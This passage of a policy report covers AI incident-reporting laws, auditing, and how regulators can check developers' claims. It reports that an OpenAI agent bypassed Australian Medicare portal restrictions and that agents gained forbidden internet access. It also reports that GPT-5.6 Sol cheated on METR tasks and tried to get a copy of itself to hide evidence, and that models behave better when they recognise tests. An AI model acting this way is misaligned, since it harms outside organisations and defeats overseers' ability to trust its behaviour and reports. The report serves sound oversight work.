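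SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category of reportable incident that can apply before anyone is harmed. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

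New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included "a model autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided the incident also gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul had negotiated changes with legislators and signed them in March 2026. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four categories almost word for word.

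New York's version is stricter in other ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and three contact people, and share the cost of the office that enforces the law, which can also add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

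In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, they report incidents by deadlines that depend on the kind of incident, and they submit a detailed report on each model before release. These documents go to the EU's AI Office, which sees more of them than the public does.

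| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public and "in detail" | Sent to the AI Office |
| Internal deployment | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, on a schedule the state accepts | No separate regular report; purely internal models may fall outside the Act |
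| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A percentage of worldwide turnover |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for some safety staff | None in the Act | General EU whistleblower law |

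Whistleblower protection matters most when a company's official reports are incomplete. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If a worker shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

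Under California's AI law, a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer outside the safety team who notices agents misbehaving has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. If the company has no duty to report an incident, keeping quiet about it may not be illegal. New York dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final text of its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

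### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these duties would work. The agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages tabled in parliament in November 2026.

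Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early in the morning of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent gained access to non-public files on the portal. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Counts of 84 days use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

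Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The incident probably falls outside most of California's definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. The deception category doesn't fit well either, because the agent got past the Australian government's restrictions but nothing in the published account suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not have applied, because the agent's task was ordinary research.

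If SB 53 had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Counting from 12 August, the latest possible discovery date, the report would have been due by 27 August. New York's amended law was not yet in force, and the incident's reportability would have been the same under it. That law requires a report within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, which here would have been by 15 August.

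New York's original definition might have covered the breach. Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, so it arguably acted "other than at the request of a user". The state would still have had to show that the incident was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach in the EU. The breach does not clearly match any of the harms in the AI Act, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks. A regulator could argue that the deadline applied, and OpenAI could reply that the damage was minor, the victim was outside the EU and the agent was an internal version that nobody in Europe could buy.

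| Law | Reportable? | Report due, counting from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August |
| New York, as amended | Almost certainly not, and not yet in force | 15 August |
| New York, as first signed | Possibly | 15 August |
| EU Act and Code of Practice | Possibly | 17 August |

In each case the report would have gone to officials in California, New York or Brussels, not Australia. California's law allows the state to pass incident reports to its own agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's refers more broadly to "other governmental entities". A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to notify the victim directly and send the regulator a copy.

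OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, so a shorter reporting deadline would have reduced only the second period. New York's 72-hour rule would have cut the maximum total from 83 days to 57. To speed up detection, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents. According to Engadget, the monitoring rule that OpenAI wants in California would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording describes the Medicare incident far better than the present definition does.

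The Australian government was also slow to act. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, rated the impact "low" and switched the portal off that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay when he announced the breach, but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had not detected it. A reporting duty works only if the recipient assigns someone to read reports and decide who else needs to know.

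### How long disclosure took in 2026

The Medicare case was not unusually slow. In the table below, the delay is the time from the event to the first public disclosure of the developer's role.

| Incident | Event | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models broke into three organisations during testing | April (earliest case) | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| OpenAI: agents in training gained forbidden internet access | By 26 May | By 26 August | About 3 months |
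| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June (Australia) | 24 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The table includes only incidents with a date for both the event and the disclosure, so it has no row for Google or Meta. Companies without a row may still have had incidents. Meta's models, for example, also hacked real systems.

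Of the four incidents, the attack on Hugging Face has by far the shortest disclosure delay, and it is the only one in which the victim raised the alarm first. Developers may disclose faster when someone else is already investigating, but four incidents are too few to prove a pattern.

After the summer, OpenAI adopted its own deadlines. According to news reports that Australian officials discussed on 18 September, it promised to publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the promise limits only the delay after that decision.

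### Compliance so far

The public knows little about how developers have complied with SB 53. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will contain only anonymous, combined information. New York's first report is due a year later.

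In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) writes that California judged the Hugging Face attack to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

Independent graders gave companies' published frameworks low scores before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against standards from other high-risk industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores depend on the graders' choice of criteria, and a company could write a good framework and ignore it. They are still a useful baseline, because if frameworks written under the law score no better, the duty to publish them has probably not improved them.

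The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers grade companies on how much they disclose about their models, supports the same conclusion. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed both the criteria and the set of companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Neither project checks whether the companies' statements are true.

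Boilerplate is one sign that reporting has become a formality. A useful framework names a test, a result that would cause concern and the action that would follow, so that the regulator can tell whether the company kept its word. If a company's summaries barely change from one quarter to the next while its models change a great deal, the regulator should ask why.

A lack of incident reports is another bad sign. California's attorney general has referred to 80 known incidents at OpenAI alone. If the state's first annual report shows few or none, the definition of a reportable incident probably excludes most of what has happened, although some developers may also have failed to report. Officials can check by comparing their files with incidents that victims, journalists and researchers have made public.

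Officials should also worry when they learn about incidents from the news. On 18 September an aide to the Australian minister responsible for Medicare read that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in other countries, and asked Services Australia whether the company was about to publish Australia's too. The government already knew about the breach, but it was relying on journalists to learn how OpenAI handled disclosure.

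Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In Congress, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### The case against disclosure

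Companies object that reporting is expensive, especially when several governments require the same facts on different schedules. A developer with customers in California, New York and the EU could face three deadlines for one incident. This duplication is a good reason to adopt common forms and deadlines, but a weak reason to drop reporting. The cost is modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. California and New York can also accept a report that meets an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

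A more serious problem with a broader definition is the number of reports it would produce. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained something suspicious, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and a small office could easily overlook the important one. A law could require developers to notify regulators immediately when an agent enters a system outside the company, and to report quarterly totals of the attempts their safeguards blocked. Regulators would then see trends without reading about every failed attempt.

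Security can justify keeping some details secret. A report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and a government database of such reports would attract attackers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already restrict access to the reports and allow companies to redact published documents. But the danger usually shrinks once the victim has repaired the system, so the secrecy need not be permanent. Software researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a weakness before they publish it. AI laws could likewise require a public account after the repair, with an extension if the danger remains.

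Governments have their own reasons to keep incidents quiet. The security chief at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. That might have protected the investigation, but it would also have let the agency delay an embarrassing announcement.

Disclosure duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never reviews its old records has nothing to report from them. OpenAI's search through past runs produced bad publicity and contributed to investigations, and a less scrupulous rival might decide it is safer not to search. New York's reasonable-belief standard helps only after someone has seen the relevant facts. A duty to monitor would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, as would lower penalties for incidents that a company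 finds and reports itself. American aviation has used the second approach since the 1970s, letting pilots avoid a penalty for certain unintentional violations if they promptly report them to a confidential system run by NASA.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure creates false reassurance. A long framework on a company's website looks like proof of safety, and officials who receive regular summaries may stop asking questions. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that honestly misunderstands its own model can therefore mislead the state without breaking the law.

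Services Australia could check OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach because the portal ran on the agency's own server. Its staff could search the logs for anything the agent had done that the company had left out. When an incident stays inside a developer's systems, the developer holds the only logs, so a regulator has no separate record to check the developer's account against.

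## Checking developers' claims through tests, audits and embedded evaluators

A regulator without records of its own can test a developer's model, read the company's files or place someone in the company's offices. Each step takes more control away from the company than the one before and lets outsiders check a different kind of claim.

### Four levels of access

An outsider with the least access sends the model questions or tasks and reads its replies, as a customer would. One successful run proves that the model can do something dangerous, but even many failures don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, more time or better tools might have brought the ability out. Filters in the finished product may also block answers that the underlying model would give. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied more than a customer gets, including a "railfree" version of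 the model and its raw chain of thought.

An outsider with access to the weights can look for abilities that a model doesn't show. They can, for example, train a copy briefly on examples of a dangerous task. If the copy becomes good at the task very quickly, the original probably had most of the ability already. Researchers can also measure the activity inside a model while it works, and alter that activity to see how the model's behaviour changes, but they can't yet read its intentions this way. The company has to trust the outsider with the weights, its most valuable property, or let the outsider work on the company's machines.

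Evaluators can use company records to check whether a developer's claims follow from its evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage (a model secretly undermining the people using it), it received an unredacted draft of the company's internal review. It also asked Anthropic to confirm, on a checklist, the assumptions behind its safety argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment in this case.

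In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's staff read further confidential material, put more than two dozen questions to the company, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)). Nobody could have established this by querying the model. The finding does not show that the risk was high.

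An evaluator working inside the company can also question employees and test its safeguards. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A request for documents would probably have missed them, because a company has no records of weaknesses it hasn't found.

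| Access | What an outsider can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Whether it shows a given ability, and how often it misbehaves in the test | Abilities the test didn't draw out, and unreleased models |
| Weights and internal activity | Abilities the model doesn't show, and signs that it recognises a test | How the company uses the model |
| Company records | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims, and results for unreleased models | Anything that nobody wrote down or handed over |
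| Working inside the company | Whether safeguards work in practice, and what employees know | Areas that are off limits or that the evaluators have no time to reach |

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times on realistic tasks and sees no dangerous act. If the true rate of dangerous acts were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n clean runs.

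If a system commits no dangerous acts in 300 test runs and the developer then runs it a million times a day, the test result is consistent with up to 10,000 dangerous acts a day. The true number may be far smaller, or zero. If the rate were one in 10,000 runs, the system would commit about 100 dangerous acts a day, and there would still be a 97% chance of seeing none in 300 test runs.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Dangerous acts per day at that limit, in a million runs |
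|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three million runs are rarely practical when an agent may work for hours on each one. Evaluators can learn more from a small test by focusing on situations where they expect trouble. Suppose a tool breaks in one run out of 10,000, and the model is dangerous only then. If an evaluator breaks the tool on purpose in 300 runs and sees nothing wrong, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous behavior in ordinary use is 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. To calculate this, the evaluator needs the developer's usage records, which show how often tools break. The evaluator must also have thought of testing broken tools. Until it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not know that broken tools made its agents probe their surroundings.

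### One model, three results

Results also depend on how evaluators score a test. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

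METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column of the table shows how each result would be treated under a hypothetical law that imposes extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Missed |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
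| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Met |

The scoring method would determine whether the same model, tested on the same tasks, fell under the extra duties. METR's usual method makes sense for measuring honest work, but it gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so a developer that wanted to stay below the trigger would have little reason to stop the model from cheating.

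METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Its staff judged from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A legislature can't prevent this kind of uncertainty, but the law could specify in advance the scoring method and which end of the confidence interval counts. If the upper end counts, GPT-5.6 Sol meets the trigger even under METR's usual method. The law also needs a default for tests that produce no usable number, because otherwise a developer benefits from a model that nobody can measure.

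### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked which came from tests. Given one test record and one real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, and the human comparison group would do so about 92% of the time.

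Models' ability to recognise tests matters because it can change their behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, such as lying about its work or deliberately underperforming. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they didn't. An unknown share of the drop may therefore come from better test recognition.

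By 2026, signs that models recognised tests were making evaluations harder to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model) describes a short preliminary test by Apollo Research in January. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment too. It also reported that OpenAI had told it of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

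This can greatly change the earlier arithmetic. If a model recognises 80% of 300 runs as tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 60 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit for such runs is then about 5%, five times the limit that the evaluator would report.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is defensible, but it means a regulator cannot treat a better test score as good news. METR says that tests before release cannot settle the question, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

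Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and researchers can reduce this problem by looking inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its staff used access that customers do not have to suppress internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

### Volkswagen on the road

Car regulators faced the same problem a decade earlier. They tested emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published driving schedule. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. It ran the emission controls properly during the test and weakened them on the road.

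In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too. After the researchers published these results in spring 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the emissions tests.

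An inspector could do the equivalent of a road test for AI by drawing a random sample of real sessions, including the company's internal ones, and comparing the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody could explain how the model distinguished tests from real use.

The comparison with emissions testing has limits. An instrument can measure exhaust gas every second, but dangerous acts by a model are rare and someone has to recognise them. Records of real use also contain customers' private information. The West Virginia researchers needed no permission from Volkswagen because anyone could buy a Jetta, whereas only the developer can provide a model that it uses internally. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised tests, but a model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it, so its developer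 can present misleading results in good faith.

### Which requirements a regulator can enforce from outside

Developers can also pass a test by choosing what to submit. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) worked out which requirements a regulator can enforce when it sees only a service's outputs. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The scheme works perfectly if every company that breaks the rule expects to lose money by entering and every company that complies expects to make a profit. They proved that a scheme that works perfectly exists only for rules under which a random mixture of two failing services always fails too (there is also a technical condition about borderline cases).

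If two services each exceed a limit on the overall rate of harmful answers, their average rate also exceeds it. This often isn't true of a checklist, where two failing services can average out to a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service must give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of questions about cyberattacks and fewer than 1% of questions about biology. One service could fail only on cyberattacks and another only on biology, while their average rates meet both limits.

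| Service | Cyberattack questions | Biology questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.6% | 0.2% | Fails |
| Model Y | 0.2% | 1.6% | Fails |
| Each question goes to X or Y at random | 0.9% | 0.9% | Passes |

The service passes even though the developer has improved neither model. The regulator can't simply reject the result, because an honest developer whose single model scored 0.9% on both lists would produce the same evidence. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 1%, but the honest developer would then fail too. The problem comes from combining checklist items that are each enforceable alone.

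For a rule based on one score r and a pass mark, the main condition is that a mixture never scores higher than the better of its parts:

r(λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≤ max[r(P), r(Q)]

Here P and Q are the patterns of results from two services, and λ is the share of questions sent to the first. A score that records a service's worst result across several groups of users can break this condition for the same reason the checklist can.

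This result about incentives assumes that companies care about expected profit and that the test results are a fair sample of what the service does. The second assumption may be false for a model that recognises tests. The result is still useful to people drafting rules because it shows that adding requirements can make a set of rules easier to get around. It also strengthens the case for deeper access, since an inspector who could read the company's records would see that the developer was switching between two failing models.

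### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor with good access may still have a reason to overlook problems. The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that requires certain polluting factories to commission yearly audits. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

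Researchers worked with a state pollution regulator and 473 factories for two years, and chose about half of the factories at random for a new auditing system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

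Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts coming from the worst polluters.

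The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would each achieve alone. AI regulators would also struggle to copy it exactly. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Choosing at random between two or three of them does less to prevent an auditor and a developer from becoming too close. Repeat checks would need a second competent team with the same access. Central payment is easier, because a regulator can charge developers a fee and pay the auditor itself, so that no auditor loses income by reporting bad news.

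Sometimes the maker's own employees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their own designs through employees whom the manufacturer pays but who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing certified much of the 737 MAX this way. The aircraft had a new system that could automatically push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the system considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know the full extent of the change. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after the sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died.

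A congressional inquiry found that 39% of the Boeing employees who answered a 2016 company survey about this certification work had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. The change during development is most relevant to AI because developers keep training and updating a model after somebody has assessed it. A rule that relies on an assessment should require a new one after a significant change, and someone other than the developer should decide which changes are significant.

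The FAA had some reason to delegate. It never had enough engineers to inspect everything, and flying in the United States had become extremely safe under the same system. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA approval over which employees could act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for managers to pressure them. AI regulators with small staffs will probably have to delegate some testing too. They can learn from Boeing's case that the testers need protection and a direct line to the agency.

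### Audit laws and government testing

Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors under SB 315, and that California will soon begin to designate and oversee private organisations that verify AI risks. A developer required to hire an auditor still chooses and pays that auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment, unless the state adds rules about both. California's approach, which began with SB 813, lets the state keep out auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest. But if developers can choose among the approved organisations, those organisations will still compete to please them. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote another California bill, AB 1405, to make AI auditors enrol in a public register. A register would help most if it also showed how often each auditor had found a problem.

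According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft federal bill, later leaked, that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The bill would also have overridden state laws on evaluation. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute avoids the problem of payment because the government funds it. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its American counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 36% of cyber tasks at apprentice level and gave some answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic welcomed the test, but another company could have refused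 it, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access for an evaluation, including to source code.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than any other developer has. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees, known as embedded evaluators, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but that it may share such details when the stakes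 justify it. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

The team can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto these findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

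Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and METR is in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, currently works on those terms. In the middle tier, evaluators can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

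METR used to work under much weaker terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Even in June 2026, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

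### What METR found in November

METR's most widely reported findings about Anthropic come from a separate project. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that the work began well before the embedded programme (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that its models had not reached it, and it invited METR to examine that claim, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

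METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, computing figures, interviews and results for unreleased models. They published their report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimates:

- Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.
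- On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- About 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research, though METR called this number very uncertain.
- Faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. It also said its own figure might be wrong, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

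Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR had inside access, and its estimate was higher because it included models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, all trained since the summer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have mistaken the data for a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

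Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. That is plausible, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. As with the 24-hour trigger, the answer depends on whether the threshold refers to the best estimate or to one end of the range. METR's estimate also describes October, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August.

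### Objections to embedded evaluators

The November report was hard for anyone else to check because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a poor one against giving the full version to a government agency with a duty of confidentiality. A law could require developers to do that.

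The team's small size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his point about staffing is sound. Six people can still learn a lot by sampling, within the limits set by the rule of three. If they read 300 randomly chosen incident files and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of all the files may still contain a problem.

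Independence is harder to assess. Anthropic requires that evaluators own no stake in the company and don't depend on it financially, and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR is funded by donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that developers give METR access and free use of their models. Anthropic itself also chose METR. An evaluator whose influence depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the developer that grants it, even if it isn't paid. METR's critical review in May and its November findings suggest that it has resisted this pressure so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next evaluator, which a developer might choose for being easier to deal with.

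Each evaluator is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does.

Anthropic's terms are all voluntary, so the company could narrow them or end the arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), now wants legislation to cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A statute could make access permanent and extend it to companies that would not volunteer. It could also let a public agency choose the evaluators, which the current arrangement does not.

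## Setting powers to delay, restrict or halt a model

METR's team at Anthropic can publish a warning about a model but cannot stop the company from using the model. Only the developer, or an authority with legal power over the developer, can do that. A legislature that creates such a power must decide which stage of a model's life cycle it covers, what triggers it, who has the burden of proof, who makes the decision, how long an order lasts and how a developer can appeal.

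### From training to continued use

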